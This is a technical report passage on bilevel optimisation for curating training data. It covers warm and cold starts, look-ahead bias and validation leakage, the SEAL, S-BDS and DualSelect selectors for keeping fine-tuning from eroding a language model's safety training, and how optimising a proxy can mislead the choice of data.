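Arbel and Mairal (2022), in *Non-Convex Bilevel Games with Critical Point Selection Maps*, put the starting point into the definition of the game. Their selection map φ(x, θ₀) gives the model reached by training on data x from the parameters θ₀. It must have two properties:

- **Criticality:** the returned model is a critical point of the training loss, meaning that the slope of the loss there is zero in every direction.
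- **Self-consistency:** if θ₀ is already a critical point, the map returns θ₀ unchanged.

Criticality is a weaker condition than membership of S(x). It allows training to settle in a local minimum, which is better than everything nearby but may be worse than the best fit elsewhere. Self-consistency is awkward for curators because training does nothing to a model that already fits the new data perfectly, however high F is. Training on any number of copies of the original example leaves the weights (0, 1) unchanged.

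With φ and θ₀ fixed, each dataset gives one model and one value of P, so the curator can rank datasets again. The learner needs only the training loss. Under the optimistic or pessimistic convention, it would also need the curator's objective to choose among tied models. In practice, that objective is usually a loss on held-out validation data, and Arbel and Mairal consider it often unrealistic in machine learning to assume that the learner can use it. In their game, the leader anticipates the result of training, and the follower has no access to the leader's objective.

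A curator who revises data in small steps also needs to know whether small changes in x produce small changes in the model. Arbel and Mairal prove that they do near local minima if the training loss is a parametric Morse–Bott function and meets some standard technical conditions. Roughly, the Morse–Bott condition means that a slight change in the data may move or bend the set of critical points but must not change its number of flat directions. Changing the target of the original example from 1 to 1.03 satisfies this condition because it only shifts the line of perfect fits. Training from (0, 0) then ends at (0.515, 0.515) instead of (½, ½).

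Raising the extra example's weight t from zero violates this condition, because the line has one flat direction when t = 0 and none when t is positive. As a result, the end point of training from (0, 0) jumps from (½, ½) to (1, 0). Arbel and Mairal illustrate a similar jump with a surface shaped like a Mexican hat, which has a circular valley of equally good minima. A slight deformation can turn one of those minima into a saddle point, which is a low point in some directions and a high point in others. Training that used to end there then moves to a different part of the valley.

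In a run of limited length, the jump in the two-weight model becomes a steep but continuous rise that steepens with longer training. *Bilevel gradient methods and the Morse parametric qualification condition* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2025) shows that a broad class of typical functions satisfies a related condition piece by piece. That suggests the learner's response is often well behaved over large regions, with problems at the borders between them. This helps little when the curator's most useful example lies on a border, as the extra example does at t = 0.

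### Cold starts and warm starts

Curators rarely find the right data on the first try, so a bilevel algorithm alternates between training the model and revising the data. Vicol and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. A cold-start algorithm resets the model to θ₀ after every revision and trains it to convergence. A warm-start algorithm continues training from the current parameters, either to convergence (a full warm start) or for only a few steps (a partial warm start).

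Warm starts are popular because they greatly reduce the number of training steps. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) explains that the previous model is usually close to a good fit for slightly revised data. Warm starts can also make the search smoother. In a test problem with several basins, *Bilevel Optimization of Topology and Hyperparameters (BOTH)* (2026) found that warm-started training crossed fewer of the barriers between basins than cold-started training.

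If the training loss is strongly convex, it has only one minimum, so full warm starts and cold starts give the same results. When several models fit equally well, the two methods can settle on different equilibria, meaning different pairs of dataset and model that no longer change. At a cold-start equilibrium, the model is the one that training from θ₀ produces on the final data. At a warm-start equilibrium, further training on the final data doesn't change the model, but training on the same data from θ₀ might produce a different one.

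The curator's starting point can also matter, because several datasets may be equally good. Vicol and colleagues prove that, for quadratic objectives, a cold-start algorithm ends at the optimal dataset closest to the one the curator began with. The proof assumes that the model restarts from zero each time and that the curator calculates the effects of revisions exactly.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

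To revise the data, the curator needs the hypergradient, which is the rate at which P changes as the data changes and the model adapts to it. Calculating it exactly requires training to convergence and then solving a huge system of equations involving the curvature of the training loss. Most methods approximate it, often by following only a few training steps.

Vicol and colleagues show that this shortcut introduces its own bias. Looking K steps ahead with step size α is roughly equivalent to adding 1/(αK) to the curvature in every direction. This makes little difference where the curvature is high, but it causes the approximation to miss most of the model's response where the curvature is low.

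The directions that separate near-ties are the low-curvature ones. In the two-weight model with t = 0.01, the curvature is about 4 across the old line of fits and about 0.01 along it. Suppose training has reached (1, 0) and the curator considers changing the extra example's target from 1 to 0. Complete retraining would move the model to (0, 1) and raise F from 0 to 1, but ten steps with a step size of ¼ would move it less than 3% of the way. A curator who looked only ten steps ahead would conclude that the wrong label was almost harmless.

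When several datasets are optimal, the approximation influences which one the curator reaches. Vicol and colleagues tested this by learning the heights of 13 synthetic points so that a curve fitted to them would pass through one real point. Many sets of heights work, and every approximation they tried found one, but better approximations gave heights closer to zero.

A short look-ahead can also pick the wrong data. *Less is More* (Das, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model with a single parameter θ can train on two sources. The first pulls θ towards 0, the value the curator wants, and the second pulls it towards 1. If θ starts at a large negative number, both sources pull it in the right direction, but the second pulls slightly harder because its target is further away. An algorithm that looks one step ahead therefore shifts weight to the second source. If θ starts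 far enough away, the first source's weight goes to 0, though the best value is 1. A longer look-ahead corrects the mistake, and the number of steps required grows only with the logarithm of the starting distance.

Das and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed amount of training, a curator should revise the weights less often and look further ahead each time. Their proofs assume that each source's loss is strongly convex, which rules out ties for the best fit. Arbel and Mairal propose a correction that uses the curvature at the current model to estimate the rest of the learner's response. In theory, this removes the bias without a longer look-ahead, but it requires more calculation.

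### How earlier data stay in the model

Warm starts have a stranger effect, which the two-weight model can reproduce. Suppose the curator alternates between two datasets of one example each, and training continues from the previous weights until it fits the current example:

| Round | Training example | Weights after training | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1), target 1 | (½, ½) | ¼ |
| 2 | (1, 0), target 1 | (1, ½) | 0 |
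| 3 | (1, 1), target 1 | (¾, ¼) | 1/16 |
| 4 | (1, 0), target 1 | (1, ¼) | 0 |
| 5 | (1, 1), target 1 | (⅞, ⅛) | 1/64 |

The dataset in round 5 is the same as in round 1, but F is sixteen times lower. The difference comes from the examples in rounds 2 and 4, which are no longer in the data but still affect the weights. Training a new model from (0, 0) on the round 5 dataset would give (½, ½) again.

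In each round, training moves the model to the nearest perfect fit for the current data. Repeating the cycle brings it ever closer to a model that fits both examples, here (1, 0). Vicol and colleagues point out that this is the Kaczmarz algorithm, a 1937 method for solving systems of equations one equation at a time.

They demonstrated the effect in dataset distillation, which compresses a large dataset into a few synthetic examples that can train a model to do well on the original. In one experiment, the original data formed two concentric rings, one for each class, and the curator could use only one synthetic point per class. A neural network trained to convergence on two fixed points drew a poor boundary between the rings. With warm starts, the two points moved during training and traced out the boundary, and the network did nearly as well as one trained on the original data. Retraining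 from scratch failed on the final pair and on every earlier pair they tried.

Another experiment compressed 10,000 images of handwritten digits into a single synthetic image with a soft label, which assigns a share of the image to each of the ten digits. The label and image together contain 794 numbers. Vicol and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten synthetic examples and with two harder collections, images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and of everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10). The table gives the percentage of original images classified correctly, first with one synthetic example and then with ten:

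| Method | Digits | Clothing | Objects and animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 30.7 / 89.1 | 33.2 / 83.0 | 17.6 / 46.9 |
| Warm start | 90.8 / 97.5 | 88.2 / 94.2 | 50.3 / 59.8 |
| Warm start, then retraining from scratch | 12.9 / 17.1 | 7.0 / 12.6 | 10.2 / 8.9 |

Random guessing would score about 10%, so the final warm-start data were almost useless for training a new model. The cold-start data looked less impressive at first but were much more useful. With one image of a digit, the cold-start label settled on a mixture of three digits, which is consistent with an accuracy of about 30%. The warm-start label kept changing and covered all ten digits during training.

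With warm starts, the model can learn more about the original images than a fixed set of 794 numbers can hold. The images affect the model only through the synthetic data, but the model learns from a long sequence of versions of that data, each revised to reduce the loss on the original images. In the curator's game, P corresponds to that loss, so the model's parameters gradually store information about the examples used to measure P.

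A low P is then weaker evidence than it appears, because the validation set has in effect become training data. Vicol and colleagues warn that this can happen even when the curator adjusts only a few settings. They also learned a transformation to apply to 50 training images. On the digits, validation accuracy was 92.8% with warm starts and 84.9% with cold starts, but 9.2% after they retrained with the final warm-start transformation.

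Retraining can also improve a model. Vicol and colleagues mention a 2016 study by Luketina and others in which a model retrained from scratch did better than one trained while its settings were being adjusted. Those settings were penalties and noise levels, which may give the validation data fewer ways to influence the model than synthetic images or transformations do.

### Validating a curated dataset

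A developer can deploy a model trained alongside the curator, but should test it on examples that were not used to revise the data. If the developer wants to reuse or publish the dataset, the curator must also freeze the data and train a new model on it. *BLISS* (2025), a method for choosing pre-training data, does this in one comparison. It learns how much to draw from each source, then trains final models on data sampled in those proportions.

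The new run should start from the same kind of weights as later users' runs. *Dataset Distillation* (2018), the original work on the subject, reached 93.76% accuracy on handwritten digits with 10 synthetic images when the network's starting weights were known. With random starting weights, 100 images gave an average of 79.50%. *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation* (2019) explains that images made for one set of starting weights contain information about those weights and do not produce high accuracy from others.

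In fine-tuning, the curator does know the starting point, because it is an existing model. The same dataset may still work differently on that model's successor. Weights on real examples may transfer better than synthetic images, which are an extreme case because the curator can adjust every pixel. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that weights learned with a model of half a billion parameters also worked for one three times as large. Its comparison of selection methods used one set of examples to choose when to stop training and a separate set for the final test.

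The length of training should match as well. In *Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning*, Ramzi, Ablin and colleagues (2023) study systems whose outer variables are tuned around a fixed number of inner steps. For a linear version of the problem, they prove that if the outer variables are flexible enough, changing the number of steps afterwards cannot reduce the loss those variables were tuned to minimize. A curator with many adjustable weights could likewise end up with data suited to a run of one particular length.

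The result of a single fresh training run still depends on its random seed, and asking that model more test questions doesn't remove this dependence. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that the answers all come from the same training run, so their random errors are correlated. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) recommend predicting the whole distribution of results across runs, because some training examples change that distribution drastically without necessarily changing its mean.

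Rare bad outcomes take many runs to find. If one run in ten produces an unsafe model, five independent runs will all look safe 59% of the time, and the curator needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. That is affordable for a small fine-tuning job but not for pre-training a large model. A developer who can afford only one run can test the resulting model, but has little evidence about what the same data would produce next time.

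## How are safety-oriented data selectors computed, and what do they gain?

A curator with 100,000 candidate examples cannot test them one at a time, because each test requires a training run. Hypergradients avoid this, but the usual ways to compute them need second derivatives of the training loss, which take a lot of memory in a large model. Penalty methods need only first derivatives, because they replace the requirement that the model minimize the training loss with a penalty for any loss above the minimum.

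*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies a penalty method to fine-tuning. It starts with a model already trained to behave safely. Even brief fine-tuning on new data can undo much of that training, so the selector, also called SEAL, is designed to find the new examples that cause this.

### How SEAL ranks examples

Each of the N candidates gets a number ωᵢ, and the softmax formula turns these numbers into weights:

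σᵢ(ω) = exp(ωᵢ) / [exp(ω₁) + … + exp(ω_N)].

The weights are always positive and add up to one. Write ℓᵢ(θ) for the model's loss on candidate i, and L(ω, θ) for the weighted training loss, which is the sum of all the σᵢ(ω)ℓᵢ(θ) divided by N. The curator's proxy P(θ) is the average loss on a separate set of safe examples. SEAL then solves

minimize over ω and θ: (1 − γ) P(θ) + γ [ L(ω, θ) − min over θ′ of L(ω, θ′) ].

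The bracketed term is zero if θ is in the response set for those weights and positive otherwise. γ, which is between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for missing the minimum.

The full algorithm trains two copies of the model. The anchored model, θ, learns from the safe data and the weighted candidates, while the auxiliary model, θ̂, learns from the weighted candidates alone. Each round draws one safe example and one candidate, j, and then makes three changes:

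1. It moves θ one step towards a lower value of (1 − γ) × (loss on the safe example) + γσⱼ × (loss on the candidate).
2. It moves θ̂ one step towards a lower value of σⱼ × (loss on the candidate).
3. It changes ω by −α [ℓⱼ(θ) − ℓⱼ(θ̂)] ∇σⱼ(ω), where α is a step size and ∇σⱼ(ω) is the direction that raises candidate j's weight fastest.

If the anchored model fits the candidate worse than the auxiliary model does, the difference in the third step is positive and the candidate's weight falls. Only the anchored model was trained on the safe data, so a large difference suggests that fitting this candidate conflicts with fitting the safe examples.

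In the two-weight model, suppose the safe set is the example (1, 0) with target 1. The candidates are the original example, (1, 1) with target 1, and the mislabelled one, (1, 0) with target 0. The auxiliary model can fit both candidates with the weights (0, 1). With a small γ, the anchored model ends close to (1, 0), which fits the original example but has a loss of about 1 on the mislabelled one. The mislabelled example therefore drops in the ranking.

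Once the selector is trained, the curator keeps the top-ranked share of the candidates and fine-tunes the original model on them, weighting them equally. This last run does not use the safe examples.

Keeping a second copy of a large model takes a lot of memory, so Shen and colleagues also offer a version that avoids this. They assume that a large model could fit every candidate almost perfectly, which would make the auxiliary model's losses close to zero. The third step then uses ℓⱼ(θ) alone. All their reported language model results come from this version.

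The shortcut changes what the ranking measures. Averaged over all candidates, its update lowers the weight of any candidate whose loss under the anchored model is above the weighted average. Suppose a harmless example is so hard that both models have a loss of 2 on it. The full algorithm leaves its weight unchanged because the two losses are equal, but the shortcut lowers its weight faster than that of an unsafe example with a loss of 1. The lowest-ranked examples that Shen and colleagues print for one model are consistent with this. One is a request for help training a dog to attack people, but another is a harmless logic question about a Lincolnshire village, and a third states where the European University Association has its headquarters.

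In these runs γ started at 0 and never exceeded 0.06, so the anchored model learned mostly from safe data. The ranking was probably close to ordering candidates by how unlikely each one is under a model trained on the safe set.

### What SEAL gained

The main experiments used RedOrca, a mixture of 90,000 ordinary instructions with responses and 22,000 potentially unsafe ones, which came from people deliberately trying to elicit harmful answers. The safe set was another 112,000 examples from the source of the ordinary ones. Every selector kept 80% of the candidates. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on all of RedOrca, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The tests were Anthropic HH (conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness), SlimOrca (ordinary instructions) and HEx-PHI (harmful instructions):

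| Model and selector | HH | SlimOrca | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, random | 50.8 | 50.8 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, SEAL | 60.2 | 53.9 | 69.3 |
| Merlinite-7B, random | 60.0 | 55.0 | 50.0 |
| Merlinite-7B, SEAL | 76.7 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B, random | 54.2 | 41.3 | 55.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B, SEAL | 62.2 | 49.5 | 54.5 |

SEAL beat random selection by an average of 8.5 percentage points on Llama and 9.7 on Merlinite. These averages include ordinary instructions, where the gains were small for both models. On Pythia, random selection did slightly better on the harmful instructions. An answer can also lose without being dangerous. In an example from the paper, both models decline to help hack a company, but the losing one goes on to recommend online tutorials.

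About 20% of the pool was potentially unsafe, so dropping 20% was close to ideal, but a real curator would not know that proportion. Shen and colleagues tried other cut-offs on Merlinite and found that safety held up when they kept anywhere from 20% to 80% of the data. At 20%, however, a random subset was just as safe, improving the safety win rate over full fine-tuning by 15.2 points, compared with 14.2 and 14.5 for two versions of SEAL. A random subset contains the same proportion of unsafe examples as the pool, so its advantage presumably came from shorter training, which gives the model less chance to lose its earlier safety training. At 80%, random selection gained only 5.0 points, while the two versions of SEAL gained 15.7 and 19.1. This difference is better evidence that the ranking works.

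Adding a small number of safety examples to the final run is a simpler remedy. SafeInstr, an existing method that adds 2% to 3%, reached 64.5% on HEx-PHI with Llama without any selector. SEAL reached 69.3%, and combining the two reached 77.3%. When all the candidates were benign, SEAL beat random selection by less than one point on average.

### When a few examples take most of the weight

For any fixed model, SEAL's weighted loss is lowest when all the weight is on the single candidate with the lowest loss, and the formula has no term to counteract this. Xiao and colleagues use such a one-example selection in a proof. They call a candidate useful if some model fits it perfectly and also has the lowest possible validation loss. If a useful candidate exists, giving it all the weight is enough to solve the curator's problem in theory.

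Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, measured the effect. On RedOrca, with a Llama model, SEAL gave 42% of the weight to 5% of the candidates. The rest had weights so small that their order meant little, which is a problem for a method that keeps the top 80%. Their own selector, S-BDS, adds the term

λ × [p₁ log p₁ + … + p_N log p_N],

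where pᵢ is candidate i's share of the total weight. This is the negative of the entropy, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread, and it is lowest when all shares are equal. With λ = 1, the top 5% of candidates received 13% of the weight. The effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted examples that would be as spread out, rose from 21% of the pool to 78%.

For a fixed model, the best shares under the new formula are proportional to exp(−γℓᵢ/λ). Candidates with lower losses still rank higher for any λ, so the entropy term does not reorder them directly. The term's benefit must come from keeping small differences between candidates measurable and from changing which candidates influence the model while the selector is still learning.

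Shi and colleagues tested S-BDS on patients' questions and doctors' answers from an online health service. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated only 28% of the original answers as relatively safe. For the safe set, it rewrote 25,000 answers and clinicians reviewed them. The candidates were another 20,000 rewritten answers, without review, and 5,000 high-risk originals. Each selector kept 20,000 of these 25,000. The table gives the percentage of answers that a language model judged safe for patients, and a score for medical ability on the Llama model:

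| Selector | Safe, Llama-3.1-8B | Safe, Qwen3-8B | Medical score, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all candidates) | 57.30 | 79.83 | 15.10 |
| Random | 62.88 | 81.76 | 14.58 |
| SEAL | 64.67 | 82.62 | 18.85 |
| S-BDS | 69.31 | 85.62 | 19.04 |

S-BDS beat SEAL, the strongest alternative, by 4.64 and 3.00 points. Random selection again accounts for a good part of the total improvement. On Llama, it raised the safe rate by 5.6 points, compared with 12.0 for S-BDS, but did not lower the proportion of high-risk answers. All runs used one random seed, so some of these differences may be luck. The rewriting instructions also followed the same five risk categories as the safety test, which gave the selectors a safe set unusually close to what the test measured.

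The composition of the final training run mattered more than the choice of selector. Shi and colleagues combined the safe set with the examples S-BDS had selected, then mixed them with 50,000 unscreened answers. Llama's safe rate was 38% with no safety data, 56% when safety data made up half of the training data, and 75% when it made up all of it. Llama's medical score was highest with the half-and-half mix.

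### Choosing the safety examples as well

SEAL and S-BDS use a fixed safe set. *Two to Tango* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that different training data threaten different safe behaviours, so the curator should choose safety examples to match the training data. Its method, DualSelect, compares gradients, the directions in which each example would move the parameters. At the start of each pass through the data, it picks the safety examples that the model fits badly and whose gradients oppose those of the new training data. For each batch, it then keeps the new examples that are easiest to fit and whose gradients agree best with those of the chosen safety examples.

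DualSelect uses a min–max formulation, minimizing over the new examples and maximizing over the safety examples. It resembles the pessimistic convention, but takes the worst case over safety examples rather than over the models in S(x).

DualSelect also corrects the training gradient at every step by adding ρ times the safety examples' gradient. If the two gradients have equal length and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.3, any ρ above 0.3 is enough for a small step to reduce the loss on the safety examples. On RedOrca, Chen and colleagues report an average safety win rate at least 5.10 points above the strongest alternative, for models with one to eight billion parameters. This gain cannot be attributed entirely to data selection, because the correction trains the model directly on safe answers.

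### The selector's model and the final model

SEAL minimizes over the weights and the model together, so if several models fit the weighted candidates equally well, it selects the one with the lowest P. This is the optimistic convention. Shen and colleagues do not describe it that way, but it follows from their formula. During selection, the safe examples pull the anchored model towards that lowest-P model. The final run does not use the safe examples, so nothing in it breaks the tie in the curator's favour.

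In the two-weight example, the joint problem puts all the weight on the original example, drops the mislabelled one, and pairs this dataset with the model (1, 0), where P is zero. A new training run from (0, 0) on the selected data ends at (½, ½), where P is ¼. The selection is correct, but the predicted model is better than the one training produces.

This also affects the question of when selection beats simply mixing the datasets. Xiao and colleagues compare bilevel selection with direct mixing, which trains on all the candidates with total weight ρ and on the trusted examples with weight 1 − ρ. They assume that some model fits every candidate, that at least one candidate is useful, and that no model which fits all the candidates also has the lowest validation loss. Selection then does better whenever

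ρ > Δ_sft / (Δ_val + Δ_sft).

Δ_sft is the smallest increase in validation loss needed to fit all the candidates, and Δ_val is the lowest average candidate loss among models with the best validation loss. Selection is therefore most clearly worthwhile when the curator has to give the noisy data a lot of weight. In the two-weight example, Δ_sft is 1 and Δ_val is ½, so the threshold is ⅔.

However, the theorem compares mixing with the model from the joint problem, not with a new run on the selected data. With ρ = ½, direct mixing gives weights (⅔, ⅓) and P = 1/9, which is worse than the joint problem's 0 but better than the new run's ¼, even though mixing kept the mislabelled example. If the curator instead adds the trusted example to the selected data, the only perfect fit is (1, 0). This agrees with the experiments in which including safety examples in the final run improved on selection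 alone.

The assumption that a model can fit every candidate causes a different problem. Softmax weights are always positive, so by the earlier reweighting argument, S(x) is the same for every finite ω and contains only models that have also fitted the harmful examples. Xiao and colleagues allow infinite values of ω, which can make a weight exactly zero, but the algorithm only reaches finite values. Neither group notes that the result for finite ω therefore applies to the algorithm.

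A small γ makes the problem hard to see during selection. Suppose the mislabelled example still has a weight of 0.001 and γ is 0.06. At (1, 0), SEAL's whole objective is below 0.0001, which looks almost perfect, but the only exact fit to the weighted data is (0, 1), where P is 1. The final cut solves this by removing low-ranked examples altogether. Stopping training before it reaches an exact fit also helps. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments on general instructions, Llama's loss on the selected data stayed between 0.83 and 0.91, far from an exact fit, so small weights could still limit an example's influence.

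Selection also discards a question along with its bad answer. Xiao and colleagues therefore have the model write new answers to some questions during training, and they give more weight to answers that are more probable under the model. On RedOrca, replacing answers to the lowest-ranked 10% of questions reduced the loss on safe data from 0.85 to 0.82. Ordinary mixing with ρ = ½ gave 0.88. They didn't report results for smaller values of ρ, where their theorem doesn't guarantee that selection has a lower loss than mixing.

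### Can gradient descent find the best weights?

A language model's loss has many hills and valleys, so even a well-defined selection problem may be hard to solve. Penalty methods are usually guaranteed to approach a stationary point, where the surface is level, but this could be a saddle point. At a second-order stationary point, the surface also doesn't curve downward in any direction.

Softmax weights can make both tests misleading. The slope that would raise a neglected candidate's weight is proportional to the weight it already has. If the mislabelled example has nearly all the weight, the original example's slope and the curvature are both close to zero. The selector can then appear to have finished while ranking the mislabelled example above the original. Keeping the weights spread out, as S-BDS does, makes this less likely.

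Xiao and colleagues prove a stronger result for a one-layer transformer, a very small language model. Although its loss is not convex, gradient descent on the penalty problem gets close to the global optimum in a finite number of steps. The proof requires that the model can fit both datasets, that its internal representations of the data are sufficiently distinct at the start, and that its vocabulary is at least as large as the total number of response tokens (pieces of text) in both datasets. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens each, the two datasets could contain only 1,280 responses in total. The global optimum is that of the joint problem, so reaching it would not remove the optimism described above.

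### Better models or faster training?

A selector's gain at the end of one experiment may disappear with more training. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes advancement, in which curation improves the performance a model can reach with unlimited data, from acceleration, in which the model reaches the same performance with fewer examples.

They show that advancement requires a gap between the uncurated training data and the target data, on which the curator measures P. Suppose there is no gap, so that with unlimited data the average training loss equals P for every model. Training to the minimum on the uncurated data then also minimizes P over all models. Training on any other dataset produces a model from the same set, so its P can't be lower. Curation can still speed up training, but it can't improve the final model's P.

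A gap does not guarantee advancement either, because the pool must contain data that can correct it. To check for a gap before paying for curation, Wang and colleagues train one baseline model, θ₀, on the uncurated data and calculate

Δ = | [T(θ₀) − R(θ₀)] − [T(θ_ref) − R(θ_ref)] |,

where T is the loss on the target, R is the loss on the training data, and θ_ref is a reference model that has not trained on those data. Subtracting the reference model's difference corrects for the fact that some text is simply harder to predict. When the target has several parts, the method makes this comparison for each part, using its share of the data, and adds up the results.

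They tested the idea on SlimPajama, a collection of text from seven sources such as books, code and Wikipedia. Five methods adjusted how much text models of 160 million parameters saw from each source, and the uniform baseline used equal amounts. In the "limited data" setting, small sources ran out and the models had to reread them. In the "missing source" setting, the target was a large web crawl that the training pool left out. The table gives perplexity, a measure of prediction error on the target, where lower is better:

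| Method | No gap (Δ = 0.076) | Limited data (Δ = 0.649) | Missing source (Δ = 0.468) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 19.71 | 28.60 | 49.19 |
| RegMix | 19.80 | 28.24 | 40.63 |
| DoGE | 20.17 | 27.62 | 40.67 |
| Skill-It | 19.68 | 27.38 | 41.08 |
| Aioli | 19.77 | 27.11 | 40.17 |
| TANDEM | 19.66 | 26.02 | 40.24 |

Every method finished ahead of equal amounts when there was a gap, but none clearly beat equal amounts without one. Without a gap, RegMix led by 3.5 partway through training but lost that lead by the end. These runs had fixed budgets, so they can show that a gain lasted until training ended but not that it would last forever. The limited-data case also fits the definition of advancement only loosely, since with unlimited data nothing would need to be reread.

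Δ is more useful as a warning sign than as a prediction of the size of the gain. The limited-data setting had the larger Δ but the smaller gain. In a separate experiment on mathematical text, however, Wang and colleagues changed only the target, and the gain rose steadily with Δ. Measuring Δ also takes little training, since a tenth of the training budget was enough to detect both gaps on SlimPajama. A Δ near zero is weaker evidence than a large one, because different kinds of text can have the same average loss.

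This account fits SEAL's results, although nobody has reported Δ for them. A fifth of RedOrca was potentially unsafe, so it differed from the safe set in a way that selection could correct. There was much less to correct in the benign pool, and SEAL gained much less there. But the theorem covers only P, so a curator who finds no gap learns nothing about the parts of F that P leaves out.

### Letting a small model choose for a large one

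Running a selector adds computation to training, so curators often run it on a smaller stand-in model to predict how the full model will respond. Shen and colleagues ranked the RedOrca data with two stand-ins, then fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Merlinite on the top 80%. Safety improved by 19.1 points with Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) and by 15.7 with Pythia (2.8 billion). Both did far better than random selection, so at least part of the ranking transferred. The comparison doesn't include a ranking made with Merlinite itself, so it doesn't show how much was lost by using a stand-in.

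The time saved depends on how much data the curator keeps. Ranking with Pythia took 14 hours and fine-tuning on the top 20% took another 3, for a total of 17 hours, about the same as the 16 hours needed to fine-tune on everything. Keeping 80% brought the total to 27 hours, although the curator can reuse the ranking in later runs.

Wang and colleagues checked whether a result from a model with 160 million parameters still held at 1.1 billion. Compared with using equal amounts of each source, TANDEM lowered perplexity by 0.05 for the small model and 0.11 for the large one when there was no gap, by 2.58 and 2.29 when data were limited, and by 8.95 and 5.31 when a source was missing. Results from the small model correctly predicted where curation would help, but they overestimated the benefit by more than half when a source was missing. RegMix uses 128 much smaller stand-ins, with a million parameters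 each. It came close to the best method when a source was missing but gained the least when data were limited.

These tests measure average losses and win rates, which are easier to predict than a particular behaviour. A stand-in has its own starting weights and implicit bias, so it can rank datasets well and still reach a different member of S(x) than the full model does. It can also give a wrong estimate of how much the full model will vary between runs, since the earlier experiments with random seeds found more variation in the smaller model.

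## When does optimizing a safety proxy lead to a less safe model?

A curator who compares datasets before training on them relies on a forecast. The true result of choosing dataset x is V(x) = F(φ(x)), and the forecast is V̂(x) = P(φ̂(x)), where φ̂ is the curator's prediction of how the learner will respond. The curator picks x̂, the dataset with the lowest forecast, although the best choice is x\*, the dataset with the lowest true result.

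Suppose the forecast is never wrong by more than ε on any dataset the curator could choose. Then

V(x̂) ≤ V̂(x̂) + ε ≤ V̂(x\*) + ε ≤ V(x\*) + 2ε.

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because x̂ has the lowest forecast. The chosen dataset's true result is therefore within 2ε of the best one. No tighter guarantee is possible from ε alone. If ε is 0.10, a dataset with a true result of 0.30 may have a forecast of 0.40, while one with a true result of 0.49 has a forecast of 0.39. The curator then picks the second, whose true result is 0.19 worse.

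An error that is the same for every dataset does no harm, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes this point about scores for language model outputs. The curator's loss is at most the difference between the highest and lowest values of V − V̂, which can be much less than 2ε.

### Where the forecast error comes from

The bookkeeping from the start of the report splits the error for each dataset:

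V(x) − V̂(x) = [F(φ(x)) − P(φ(x))] + [P(φ(x)) − P(φ̂(x))].

If the first bracket is at most ε₁ in size and the second at most ε₂, then ε is at most ε₁ + ε₂ and the curator loses at most 2ε₁ + 2ε₂. A better stand-in model can reduce ε₂ but not ε₁, so the proxy's error would remain in full even if the curator could predict the learner perfectly.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) similarly separates misspecification, where the objective differs from what the developer intended, from training's failure to satisfy the objective it was given. Training falls short for three reasons: the model may be unable to represent the ideal solution, the data are finite, and training stops before reaching the minimum. Only the unforeseen part of these shortfalls counts towards ε₂, because the curator's forecast already accounts for the predictable part.

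Reducing one error can increase the other. A curator who worries most about missed dangerous requests might give those examples extra weight, so that training reflects how harmful each error is. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, points out that this also changes what the model learns. With the usual penalties on complexity, the weighting can pull predicted probabilities towards the middle until risky and harmless cases get nearly the same score, and changing the cut-off later cannot separate them. Gans's theorem applies only if the weighting makes extra information less valuable to the learner, which some common weightings do not do. Weighting can also be the better choice if users would struggle to apply the right cut-off.

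### Three datasets

Suppose the curator can predict the learner perfectly, so that the forecast is simply P, and has three datasets to choose from:

| Dataset | P | F | F − P |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

With only A and B available, the curator picks B, and F falls from 0.30 to 0.22. The proxy's error on A and B is at most ε = 0.02, so B is guaranteed to be within 0.04 of the best choice, and here it is the best. If C becomes available, the curator picks C, and F rises to 0.60. The proxy is as accurate on A and B as before, but including C raises ε to 0.55. The curator's choice is then guaranteed only to be within 1.10 of the best, which rules nothing out because F runs from 0 to 1.

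Enlarging the pool can only lower the best forecast, so it always looks like progress to the curator, but it can raise ε and never reduces it. Wahi similarly proves that, for language model systems, enlarging the set of behaviours an optimizer can reach never reduces the largest possible gap between the score and the true quality. The distance the optimizer moves from its starting point is a poor guide to the danger, because the score may be badly wrong near that point and accurate far from it.

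A curator might want a proxy that never ranks two datasets in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows how demanding this requirement is. It studies agents that choose a policy, or rule for acting, in an environment with finitely many states and actions. A wrong objective and a wrong prediction of the environment's response cause the same kind of failure, in which two policies are ranked in the wrong order. If the policies form a continuous range, two ways of scoring them either agree on every comparison or reverse at least one, unless one of them gives every policy the same score.

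The core of the proof also applies to a curator with continuous weights. If the directions of steepest improvement in V and V̂ differ at some setting of the weights, some small change improves one and worsens the other. With a finite list of policies, under mild conditions, there is a wrong but useful objective that never reverses the true ranking of two policies. This is a 2022 result by Skalse and others, which the paper corrects slightly. The paper finds no such guarantee for a wrong prediction of the learner's response.

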